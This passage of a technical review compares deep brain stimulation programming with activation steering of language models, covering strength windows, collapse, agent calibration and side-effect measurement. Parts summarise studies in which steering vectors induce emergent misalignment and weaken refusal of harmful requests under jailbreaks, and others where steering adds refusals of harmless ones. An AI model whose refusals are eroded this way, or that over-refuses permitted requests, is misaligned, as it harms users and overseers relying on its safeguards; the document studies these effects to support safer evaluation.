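Amplitude mainly determines how far the stimulation reaches. Kuncel and Grill (2004), in *Selection of stimulus parameters for deep brain stimulation*, cite animal studies in which 3 mA affected nerve tissue up to 5 mm from the electrode, far enough to reach beyond the STN.

Stimulation at 5–10 Hz can make movement worse than no stimulation, so lowering the frequency does not simply weaken the effect. *Effects of low-frequency stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus on movement* reports how fast patients could tap a finger at 5, 10 and 20 Hz. On the 17 sides of the body where tapping was normal without stimulation, it became significantly slower at 5 and 20 Hz, with a similar trend at 10 Hz. On the 18 sides where tapping was already slow, frequency made no significant difference. A clinician who tested only the more impaired patients could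 have missed this slowing.

Pulse width affects which fibres respond. In *Pulse duration settings in subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Steigerwald, Timmermann and colleagues (2017) measured both thresholds in 15 patients at two pulse widths. Neither the patient nor the examiner knew which width was in use.

| Pulse width | Onset (mA) | Ceiling (mA) | Window (mA) | Charge per pulse at onset (nC) |
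|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 μs | 2.31 | 4.63 | 2.32 | 138 |
| 30 μs | 3.05 | 6.87 | 3.82 | 92 |

Halving the pulse width raised the onset by 32% and the ceiling by 48%. Computer models suggest that short pulses are less likely to activate thick fibres far from the electrode, which would explain why the ceiling rose more. A clinician who measured only the new onset and assumed that the ceiling had risen in proportion would have put it at 6.1 mA instead of 6.9 mA. This underestimate would have been harmless, but if the ceiling had risen less than the onset, the same assumption could have led to an overdose.

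The average onset at 60 μs is also higher than any onset in the earlier study, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 mA. The patients and devices differed, but the method may matter too. Steigerwald and colleagues started near the ceiling and lowered the amplitude until rigidity returned, and they counted a side effect only if it lasted two minutes. Thresholds from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers state how they measured them.

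A recommended limit on charge density also protects the tissue, and it applies even if the patient notices no side effects. The older stimulators that Kuncel and Grill describe offered 25,480 combinations of voltage, pulse width and frequency, of which 12,964 stayed within this limit. On their conservative assumptions, a clinician could use the full 10.5 V with 60 μs pulses, but only 2 V with 450 μs pulses.

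The usual pulse width of 60 μs and frequency of 130 Hz are only a starting point. Schedlich-Teufer, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson’s disease*, followed 145 patients in Cologne. Three months after surgery, 59% still had the basic settings, which combine those two values with current spreading in all directions from one level of the lead. After a year, only 26% did, and pulse widths across the group ranged from 30 to 90 μs and frequencies from 60 to 204 Hz. In the patients who kept the basic settings all year, the median charge per second still rose by about a third between 3 and 12 months. Their pulse width and frequency had not changed, so the increase must have come from amplitude.

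### How a model's answers change with strength

Steering also has an onset and a ceiling, but the wanted effect may decline before the strength reaches its maximum. Bas and Novak varied the steering coefficient from 1 to 20 for their 50 behaviours. The target trait typically grew stronger at low coefficients, peaked, and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. These curves have no obvious break to mark the ceiling, so a researcher has to decide in advance how much loss of coherence and relevance is acceptable.

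The window also depends on the vector. When Bas and Novak built a vector for a vegan persona from only a few examples, the trait peaked at a low coefficient. With vectors built from more examples, the trait kept getting stronger at higher coefficients, and the answers stayed coherent over a wider range. A team that improves its steering vector therefore has to measure the window again, even if it still steers at the same layer.

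Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* how misleading a single strength can be. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to write insecure code, and took the average difference between its activations and those of the original model. They added this vector to the original model's activations at the first 16 layers and gave the model 313 harmful requests. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent.

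| Strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.3%) | 313 |
| 2 | 27 (8.6%) | – |
| 2.5 | 117 (37.4%) | – |
| 3 | 40 (12.8%) | 63 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

Raising the steering strength can reduce the number of misaligned answers simply by making the model incoherent. Strengths 1 and 5 produced similar numbers of misaligned answers, but the model still answered coherently at strength 1 and produced almost nothing readable at strength 5. The number also fell between strengths 2.5 and 3 because the model was breaking down, and 40 of the 63 coherent answers at strength 3 were harmful. A safety team that steers against a harmful behaviour could likewise credit the vector for a reduction that came from incoherence.

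The strengths in this table are multiples of the vector's length, applied at 16 layers, so readers can't compare them directly with those from other studies. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses a unit that is easier to compare across studies, the average length of the activations at the steered layer. Its steering was meant to make a small Qwen model respect a user's wish for acknowledgement instead of feedback. The model did so on 65% of 60 messages without steering, 82% at a strength of 0.5, and 98% at 1.0, but at 1.5 its text was no longer coherent.

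### Why the effect rises and then falls

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the rise and fall mathematically. They use a simplified language model in which every concept is a separate set of words. Each word has a score M, its average log probability after prompts about the target concept minus its average log probability after the contrasting prompts. Steering with a difference-of-means vector at strength α then changes the word's probability as follows:

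new probability ∝ old probability × e^(α·M)

A word becomes more likely as α increases, as long as its M is higher than the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. But that average rises with α, because steering shifts probability towards words with a high M. Eventually the average exceeds the M of every word except those with the highest M.

In an invented example, a model steered towards weddings has three possible next words: "wedding" (M = 2), "cake" (M = 1) and "budget" (M = 0).

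| α | "wedding" | "cake" | "budget" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Moderate steering makes "cake", a word that fits the concept, three times as likely, but strong steering makes it less likely than it was without steering. At α = 5, the model outputs "wedding" almost every time, even when the word doesn't fit the sentence. This resembles the repetition that researchers see in heavily steered models.

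The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt because the model's starting probabilities differ. A fixed strength can therefore be too weak for one prompt and past the peak for another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to the prompt.

They also prove that very weak steering increases the model's prediction error on its training text in proportion to the square of the strength. If the wanted effect grows in proportion to the strength itself, doubling a weak strength doubles that effect but quadruples the increase in error. That would explain why weak steering can help before it does noticeable harm.

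The theory's predictions held up qualitatively in tests on eleven language models, even though real concepts do not divide the vocabulary into separate lists and real prompts mix several concepts. The theory describes the shape of the curve, but a researcher still has to run the model to find where the onset and ceiling lie.

### The control-window law

Liu tries to predict the window in advance for single neurons. The law uses the cosine from Liu's right triangle, which measures how far the steered stream points along the added direction. With g as the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream (the same quantity as a), the cosine is:

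c = g/√(1 + g²)

The researcher raises g until the behaviour changes and records the value of c at that point, which Liu calls the trigger. Raising g further eventually makes the output collapse into repetition or scrambled text, and the value of c when this happens is the collapse ceiling. Under the control-window law, a neuron can control the behaviour coherently only if the trigger is below the ceiling.

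To find the ceilings, Liu drove 24 randomly chosen neurons per model until the text became highly repetitive. The average results convert as follows:

| Model | g at collapse | Ceiling c |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The trigger for switching language is about 0.3, which corresponds to g ≈ 0.31. In Qwen3-4B, the neuron that switches the output from English to Chinese had a trigger of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.84, so it worked from g ≈ 0.34 to g ≈ 1.55, a wide window. The neuron that makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add had a similar window. In Gemma, a neuron with the same trigger would have almost no window, because the text would collapse at about the strength that switched the language.

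Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to the fact that almost all the length of its residual stream lies along one dimension. A vector that is short relative to the whole stream can still overwhelm the other dimensions, where much of the computation happens. This explanation is incomplete, since Phi-3.5-mini also has a fairly concentrated stream but is as robust as the Qwen models. Still, a strength of 0.3 is mild in Llama and destructive in Gemma, so expressing strength relative to the stream does not make it equivalent across models.

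The strength needed to trigger an effect also depends on how much of the answer the researcher reads. At c = 0.28, the language neuron switched the output at the first token. At 0.20, the switch took 96 tokens, so a test that stopped after 20 would have found no effect. The arithmetic neuron never changed the answer within the first six tokens at any of 13 strengths, and its effect appeared at the eighth token. Clinicians have the same problem with slowness of movement, which Kuncel and Grill note can take hours or days to improve fully.

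Liu acknowledges that the law is close to a definition. If "control" means that the behaviour changes while the text stays coherent, the change has to come before the collapse. The real test is to predict the two limits before running the experiment. Liu predicted whether each of 15 new neurons had a usable window and was right about 11. Ten did have one, so always guessing "yes" would have been right about 10.

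The predictions of the ceiling were more useful, with an average error of 0.14 in c, or about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. Liu had no comparable way to calculate the trigger and estimated it from the type of behaviour. A researcher can therefore predict roughly where the text will collapse but has to measure where the wanted effect begins. Liu has not yet tested the law on ordinary steering vectors. Because the ceiling marks complete collapse, answers may become irrelevant or wrong well before a model reaches it.

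### Chat and agents need different strengths

Developers often calibrate a steering vector in chat and then use it in an agent. Pinto measured full curves of effect against strength in both settings, using simulated tools for the agent. The table gives the strength that produced half the maximum effect in the experiments that did not try to reduce refusals.

| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat |
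|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

A developer who kept the chat setting would therefore steer the Gemma agent much more strongly than intended and the Llama agent too weakly. The evidence for an upward shift is weaker, since only Llama clearly showed one. When Pinto excluded the strengths at which readings became unreliable, the estimated shift was still upward, but its confidence interval just included zero.

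In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector's effect in the agent was ten times its effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another. Researchers who tested only one of those strengths would have concluded that steering works better or worse in agents, depending on which one they chose.

Measuring a full curve can give a misleading half-effect strength if the curve extends past the point where the text collapses. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response reached almost 100% at a strength of 30, then fell to zero at 43 as the text broke down. The fit included this fall as part of the normal response and put the half-effect strength at 37, more than twice the chat value. The raw data suggested that the agent needed slightly less strength than chat. Pinto excluded this result, although it would have been the largest upward shift in the study.

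Pinto also checked whether a simple correction could replace the second measurement. The residual stream was 9–14% shorter in the agent than in chat, so the same vector was longer relative to it. On that basis, every model should need less strength in the agent, but Llama needed more. Two other explanations, based on the model's starting activations and on how much of the added vector reaches later layers, also didn't explain the pattern. For now, the agent's window can be found reliably only by measuring it.

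### Choosing a strength for layer 16

In the invented example of a model steered to agree less with false claims, the team chose layer 16, where the window in chat ran from 0.08 to 0.22. The middle of that window, 0.15, would be a natural choice if the model were used only for chat.

Suppose the team also wants to use the model as an agent, and both thresholds shift by the same factor as Gemma's half-effect strength. Multiplying them by 0.62 gives a window of 0.05 to 0.136 for agent use. A strength of 0.15 would then be harmful, and 0.13 would be barely safe. A strength of 0.10 falls within both windows, with some room on either side.

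A strength of 0.13 may not be even barely safe. The team tested in steps of 0.02, so it knows only that harm began above 0.20 and no higher than 0.22. The scaled ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 0.124 to 0.136.

Scaling the ceiling at all is an assumption, because Pinto's factor describes the half-effect strength, and harm may not also begin at 62% of its former strength. Even for the wanted effect, the lower and upper parts of the curve moved by different amounts in three of Pinto's five main comparisons. Steigerwald and colleagues found that changing the pulse width in patients raised the ceiling by a larger factor than the onset. If the agent's ceiling were half the chat value, it would be 0.11, and a strength of 0.10 would leave almost no margin.

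The onset could also shift upward. With Llama's factor of 1.21, it would rise to 0.097, so 0.10 would only just work. The team can use 0.10 as the first strength to test in the agent, but it should not deploy the agent based on this calculation.

### A standard for setting the strength

Researchers should report strength relative to the residual stream, publish the whole curve, and measure it again in each setting where they use steering. This advice is an inference from the experiments above, and no one has yet shown that teams who follow it build safer systems.

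Relative strength makes results easier to compare, though not perfectly. Across the six experiments Pinto considered reliable, the half-effect strength in chat varied 479-fold in raw units and about 22-fold after dividing by the length of the stream. The report should also state which layers and tokens received the vector, because applying the same strength at 16 layers is a much larger intervention than applying it at one.

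The curve should show both the wanted effect and coherence at every strength tested, including strengths that are clearly too high. Without the high strengths, readers can't tell how close the chosen setting is to the ceiling. Researchers also need to state how long the answers were and what loss of quality they counted as unacceptable, since either can move a threshold. If they fit a curve to find the onset, they should leave out the strengths at which the text has collapsed.

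*Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment* offers a useful model for the repeated measurement. The stimulator could adjust its own amplitude, but only between two limits that the researchers had set for each participant. They found those limits by testing amplitudes in random order while the participant performed a walking task, because they wanted to improve walking. They also capped the upper limit at 125% of the participant's usual amplitude, regardless of the test results. A steering team can likewise measure both thresholds on the tasks its agent will perform, and set a maximum that no automatic adjustment can exceed.

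## Finding side effects

The upper limit of a therapeutic window depends on which harms the tester looks for. A clinician who watches only for muscle contractions will record a higher limit than one who also asks about mood. Similarly, a researcher who scores only coherence may choose a steering strength at which the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

Clinicians know from anatomy where many side effects of DBS come from. Researchers who steer neural networks have no comparable guide, and a steering vector meant to change one behaviour often changes twenty or thirty others.

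### Working backwards from a side effect

The STN lies among fibres and nuclei that control muscles, sensation and eye movements. Most side effects begin when current spreads into one of these structures, so a clinician can often tell from the side effect which way the current has spread. The table gives the main examples from *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders*.

| Side effect | Probable source | Position |
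|---|---|---|
| Pulling of the face, other muscle contractions | Internal capsule, which carries movement commands from the cortex | Outer side and front of the STN |
| Strained speech | Internal capsule | Outer side and front of the STN |
| Tingling on the opposite side of the body | Medial lemniscus, which carries sensation from skin and joints | Below and behind the STN |
| One eye turns, double vision | Fibres of the oculomotor nerve | Below the STN, towards the midline |
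| Both eyes turn together | Fibres from the cortex that direct the gaze | Upper front edge of the STN, on the outer side |
| Nausea, heavy sweating | Hypothalamus and red nucleus | Towards the midline and the front |
| Mania | Parts of the STN involved in emotion | Lower and inner STN |

If stimulation makes one eye turn, the current has probably spread too far towards the midline, but if both eyes turn together, it has probably spread too far outwards. A clinician who noted only that the eyes had moved could therefore shift the current the wrong way.

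Speech problems are harder to trace to a cause. About a quarter of patients with STN stimulation develop slurred or strained speech. The current may be reaching the internal capsule or, on the other side of the nucleus, fibres from the cerebellum, but stimulating the left STN itself can also affect speech.

Involuntary movements during the first programming sessions are an encouraging side effect, because they usually mark the contact that will relieve symptoms best. In one patient, the contacts that made both eyes turn were also the most effective. Anatomy therefore gives the clinician a probable explanation to check, and it works best for visible effects that appear within seconds.

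### Depression from a single contact

*Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a side effect that nobody was looking for. The patient, a 65-year-old woman in Paris, had had Parkinson's disease for 30 years and had no history of depression or other psychiatric illness. Ten days after surgery, her doctors tested all four contacts on each of her two leads.

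When the doctors stimulated through the lowest contact on the left at 2.4 V, her face showed profound sadness within five seconds. She leaned to the right, began to cry, and told them that she felt guilty and useless and no longer wanted to live. She said she was not in pain, and her Parkinson's symptoms did not change. The depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after the doctors switched off the current. For the next five minutes she was unusually cheerful, joking with the examiner and pulling his tie.

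The doctors repeated the test with her consent on two days, about three weeks after surgery, without telling her whether the stimulation was real. On the first day, she had taken no levodopa for 12 hours. Switching off both leads raised her UPDRS-III motor score from 10 to 35, but her mood stayed normal, so severe Parkinson's symptoms alone did not explain the depression. Stimulation through the lowest left contact then brought the depression back within seconds. On the second day, levodopa had relieved most of her symptoms, and the same contact still made her depressed. Pretend stimulation had no effect, and no other contact produced the reaction.

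Scans showed that the contact was in the substantia nigra, a nucleus just below the STN. It was 2 mm below the two contacts that relieved her symptoms on that side. The doctors used those two for treatment, along with one on the right, and a month after surgery she no longer needed medication for Parkinson's disease. None of the other 19 patients treated at the centre had become depressed during the same tests. Bejjani and colleagues could not say whether her anatomy or the position of her lead was unusual.

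The clinicians would have rejected her contact anyway, because it did nothing for her movement. A contact that helps movement but harms mood is more dangerous. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes a 58-year-old man who developed major depression after surgery despite excellent control of his movement symptoms. The depression did not respond to treatment, but it disappeared abruptly when his doctors switched to a higher contact. Had they examined only his movement, they would have judged the original setting a success.

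Even a mood questionnaire can be hard to interpret. *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Simmons and Dashtipour, 2015) describes a man who became depressed within 90 seconds of stimulation. His depression score was 15 before stimulation, 19 during it and 6 afterwards. The two scores without stimulation differed by 9 points, more than twice the rise that stimulation seemed to cause, so a single comparison would have measured the effect poorly. The paper also notes that depression affects 2–8% of patients after DBS and usually develops gradually, so most cases would not appear during a programming session.

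### Mood, impulsivity and verbal fluency

Controlled trials are more reassuring about depression. According to *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms*, two large randomised trials found no difference in depression after six months between patients with STN stimulation and patients on medication alone. This is compatible with the individual cases, because if 4% of patients worsened by 10 points on a depression scale and the rest did not change, the average would worsen by only 0.4 points.

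The cause is also hard to establish when depression appears weeks later. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists possible causes, including the site of stimulation, the patient's predisposition, and a sudden cut in dopamine medication after surgery.

For impulsivity, the benefit and the side effect may come from the same fibres. In a go/no-go task, the patient responds to one signal and holds back for another. *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (August 2026) tested 19 patients on this task with stimulation on and off. Stimulation made them respond faster, but they also responded more often when they should have held back. Both changes were associated with how much the stimulated volume overlapped fibres between the subthalamic nucleus and a part of the cortex that prepares movement.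 If the same fibres do produce both effects, a clinician cannot always keep the faster responses and avoid the impulsivity by choosing a better site.

Whether a test detects impulsivity depends on how hard it is. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* describes a study by Hershey and colleagues in which patients made more errors under stimulation when 83% of the signals called for a response, which made holding back difficult. Stimulation made no significant difference when half the signals called for a response. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* reviews four studies, with 108 patients in total, of another kind of impulsivity, taking a small reward now instead of a larger one later. It did not change in any of them.

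Studies also disagree about where in the STN the effect arises. One study in the same review linked failures to hold back with the lower part. But in *Subthalamic Nucleus Subregion Stimulation Modulates Inhibitory Control*, stimulating that part helped patients cancel a movement they had already begun to prepare. They needed 250 milliseconds, compared with 294 with upper stimulation and 317 in a separate group without stimulation. *Mapping movement, mood, motivation and mentation in the subthalamic nucleus* tested an upper and a lower contact in each of 74 patients. Neither changed average go/no-go performance, and anxiety improved more with the lower one. Clinicians can suspect the lower STN when a patient becomes manic, but they can't assume that stimulating it only does harm.

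The most common cognitive side effect is a decline in verbal fluency, the ability to quickly produce words that begin with a given letter or belong to a given category. *Reduced Verbal Fluency following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports it in 30–40% of patients. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Subthalamic Nucleus on Neurocognitive Function* pooled comparisons with drug treatment. In standardised effect sizes, fluency fell by 0.84 for letters and 0.41 for categories, learning and memory fell by 0.31, and executive functions such as planning hardly changed (0.03). A patient could therefore do well on most of a cognitive examination and still have noticeable trouble finding words.

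Part of this decline may come from the operation. Tröster, Jankovic and colleagues (2016), in *Neuropsychological outcomes from constant current deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, randomly assigned 101 patients to start stimulation immediately and 35 to start three months later. Letter fluency declined in both groups, and *Is Deep Brain Stimulation Associated With Detrimental Effects on Cognitive Functions* attributes this partly to small injuries around the leads. After a year, the decline was larger in the immediate group. But by then the delayed group had also had nine months of stimulation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the current. Pennings, Verwijk and colleagues (2026), in *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease*, still describe the cause as unclear.

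### How many behaviours a steering vector changes

Researchers have usually looked for the side effects of steering with a few measures they chose themselves. Ong and colleagues instead steered each of 67 behaviours and measured the effect on all the others. They call the result a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety.

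For each vector, they ran the model on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four answers at each strength. That makes 1,920 answers per behaviour and about 128,000 per model. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, then averaged the slopes:

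side effect = average slope × width of the range of strengths

The range includes only strengths at which the text stayed intact. If, hypothetically, the score for giving examples rises by 10 points per unit of strength and the range is 0.04 wide, the side effect is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 points.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of behaviours with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
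| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Most of these side effects are modest, but some are as large as an intended effect. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised its tendency to offer unrequested suggestions by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied widely between vectors. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

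A single pattern explains about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Vectors that make a model elaborate more tend to increase its initiative, examples and explanations, and vectors that make it terse reduce all three. Length accounts for at most 19%, so the pattern isn't just an artefact of longer answers. A researcher could catch many side effects by checking whether answers have become more or less elaborate. But removing this pattern leaves about half of the individual side effects largely unchanged, and in the two Gemma models most of the effects on core safety behaviours lie outside it.

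A language model assigned the scores, and the human check on them was limited. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours, and these ratings met the study's criterion for agreement with the model's on only four. A second language model ranked the answers in much the same order as the first. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single entry in the matrix.

### Why similar directions do not predict side effects

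Ong and colleagues found that steering towards one behaviour often fails to increase another, even when the two steering directions point almost the same way. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

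No measure of similarity can predict such a pair, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, so the measure must predict the same sign in both directions. Even the best measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found a similarly weak relationship across seven behaviours in four models.

One reason is that the layers after the steered one transform the added vector before it affects the output. Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast side effects by estimating that transformation. They used about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary, unsteered answers per model to learn a matrix W, which predicts activations four or five layers later from those at the steered layer. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering along v is:

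predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is (1, 0) and the probe is (0, 1). They are at right angles, so comparing their directions predicts no effect. But if W maps v to (0.5, −0.4), the forecast is −0.4, meaning that steering should suppress the second behaviour.

Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68–78%, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50–58%. Ordinary similarity got the sign right in 66–75%, and the difference between it and the forecast could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviours with no working steering vector.

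The forecast is much less useful for finding the most serious side effects, because the cases it flagged included only about a fifth of the largest measured ones. The size of a side effect depends mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour is to any vector. When Ong and colleagues chose the five behaviours that had changed most under other vectors, an average of 2.1 to 2.7 of them were among the largest tenth of side effects, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 of the five that the forecast ranked highest.

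A panel chosen without any such information would miss nearly all of the side effects. Suppose a vector changes 25 of the other 66 behaviours and a researcher tests five at random. On average, the panel would include 5 × 25/66, or about 1.9, of the changed behaviours, and the other 23 would go unnoticed. There is also an 8% chance that the panel would include none of them, and the vector would appear to have no side effects.

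### Costs to safety and ability

The side effects that matter most for safety involve refusal, which steering can strengthen or weaken. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards ordinary traits not explicitly about refusal. Without a jailbreak, the share of harmful requests that succeeded typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, it rose by as much as 57 points for some traits and fell by as much as 50 for others. One vector that strengthened refusal of harmful requests also made a model refuse many more harmless ones. A team that tested only harmful requests without jailbreaks would have underestimated how much steering can weaken refusal and missed the added refusals of harmless requests.

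A trait's name was a poor guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems, for example, made models refuse more. Li and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the overlap between the vector and the model's refusal direction. In five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors affected one kind of jailbreak.

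Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in their three models. However, they measured how strictly models treated borderline requests without jailbreaks, so the two results may not conflict directly. In Li and colleagues' experiments, removing the overlapping part of each vector typically reduced its effect by only 15–25%, which suggests that overlap is only part of the explanation. A large overlap with refusal is probably a reason for concern, but a small overlap is not evidence that a vector is safe.

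A vector can also spread harm from one subject to others. The insecure-code vector that Cao and colleagues took from a fine-tuned model made the original model give harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety tests, most of which had nothing to do with programming. These answers contained fewer traces of code than the fine-tuned model's harmful answers, so a reader would have less reason to suspect the source. Vectors from other narrow sets of bad examples, such as bad medical advice, also made the original model's answers more harmful. The effect appeared in several model families, with varying severity. Testing a vector only in the subject it came from can therefore miss most of the harm, although these vectors came from deliberately bad training data and the study doesn't show that an ordinary vector would have the same effect.

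Lost accuracy is easier to measure. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that steers a model by selecting features from a sparse autoencoder. They asked for 14 styles, such as concise or humorous, while the model answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Correct answers | Unsteered | Prompted for the style | Steered |
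|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 64% | 66% | 46% |
| Llama-70B | 86% | 87% | 73% |

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the style. Steering Llama-8B to be concise left its accuracy at 61%, but steering it to be educational reduced accuracy to 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Some of the loss came from damaged text, because Llama-8B's average coherence fell by half and an answer without a recognisable final choice counted as wrong. Weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less, but it might also have produced less of the style.

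Raj addressed this trade-off by choosing the strength with the largest wanted effect that kept losses on three ability tests within a fixed limit. Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of settings still had the wanted effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with a limit of 3 points. The 1-point limit may have failed some harmless settings by chance. If steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the margin of error is already about 1 point.

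More importantly, settings that passed all three tests could still reduce abilities that Raj had not included in the selection. A wider panel of tests reduces this risk, although it can also make steering look less attractive. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 15 measures to compare 23 methods on two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with the wanted effect, and no steering method had a stronger effect than a prompt without worse side effects overall. That includes the learned steering at all layers that came first in Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison. When prompts were in other languages, the wanted effect often remained, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

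### There is no anatomy of a network

A researcher who finds that a steered model has become less truthful has no guide to what else to test, unlike a clinician who sees a patient's face pull to one side and knows which other structures lie nearby.

The cross-effect matrix is the closest thing steering has to a brain atlas. A brain atlas applies, with some adjustment, to almost every patient, but each model needs its own matrix. The broad pattern of elaborate and terse answers recurred in all three models, but the vectors with the most side effects differed from model to model. Each matrix also covers only the layer, range of strengths and behaviours that the researchers tested.

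Side effects are at least much easier to measure in a model than in a patient. Ong and colleagues' figures imply that measuring the whole matrix for one model takes about 180–210 hours on a single graphics processor. A team with one vector needs only one row, which would take about three hours for a model of this size. Such a team therefore has little reason to rely on a forecast or to test only five behaviours.

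Even a good map of the brain can miss side effects. The anatomy had not led Bejjani and colleagues to expect depression from stimulation, and they discovered it because the patient's face changed and she told them how she felt. A steered model's answers rarely mention any change, so someone has to look for side effects by comparing answers with and without steering.

### A standard for finding side effects

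Researchers should test every vector on a fixed panel of measures, then run an open-ended search for changes that the panel doesn't cover. No one has tested this combination as a safety procedure. The case for it rests on Raj's finding that a panel can miss real losses, and on the clinical cases in which doctors found a side effect outside the movement examination.

The panel should cover at least four areas:

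- capability, including knowledge, reasoning and following instructions
- refusal in both directions, with harmful requests and with harmless ones that sound harmful
- honesty, including truthful answers and admitting uncertainty
- traits unrelated to the target, especially those that have changed under other vectors

Yang and colleagues' published suite provides measures for much of the first three. The refusal tests should include jailbreaks, because Li and colleagues found the largest changes there. As with the smallest worthwhile change, the team should set the panel and the acceptable loss on each measure before seeing any results. It also needs enough questions to detect a loss of that size.

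For the open-ended search, the team can collect steered and unsteered answers to varied prompts, including long conversations, several languages and the tasks the model will be used for. Human or model reviewers should see the answers in random order, without knowing what the vector is for, and describe any differences they notice. The team can then turn each description into a measure and test it on new prompts, since reviewers who read enough pairs will find some differences by chance.

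The search also has to be large enough to find rare effects. If a side effect appears in 1% of answers, a reviewer needs to read about 300 steered answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For an effect that appears in 0.1% of answers, the reviewer needs to read about 3,000.

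## Reducing side effects

Some side effects of stimulation fade while the current stays on. Early involuntary movements often fade this way, and *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* recommends raising the amplitude in very small steps and waiting for the movements to stop after each step. If a side effect persists, the clinician checks a scan to see where the lead lies, then tries to remove the side effect without losing the benefit. The table lists the options, with replacing the lead as the last resort.

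| Clinician's option | Main cost | Nearest counterpart in steering |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the amplitude | Less relief of symptoms | Lower strength |
| Move to another contact | New thresholds to measure | Another layer |
| Aim the field with segments or paired contacts | Longer programming; paired contacts use more energy | Remove the vector's overlap with a protected direction |
| Shorten the pulse | Higher amplitude; some devices can't do it | Steer only a few attention heads or features |
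| Stimulate only when needed | Extra calibration; needs a reliable signal | Conditional, target-point or capped steering |
| Replace the lead | Another operation | Build a new direction |

### Lowering the strength or moving the site

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to lower the stimulation amplitude, and lowering it on one side may be enough. In patients whose gait froze, lowering the amplitude of the lead on the side of the brain opposite the leg that had responded better lengthened their strides and reduced freezing.

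A small reduction in strength can also be worthwhile in steering. If Taimeskhanov and colleagues' square law for weak steering applies, halving the strength removes three-quarters of the added prediction error while roughly halving the wanted effect. But the law describes average error, so a particular side effect, such as a loss of refusals, may not shrink as fast.

If a lower amplitude no longer relieves the symptoms, the clinician can switch to a backup contact, usually one higher on the lead if the side effect is psychiatric.

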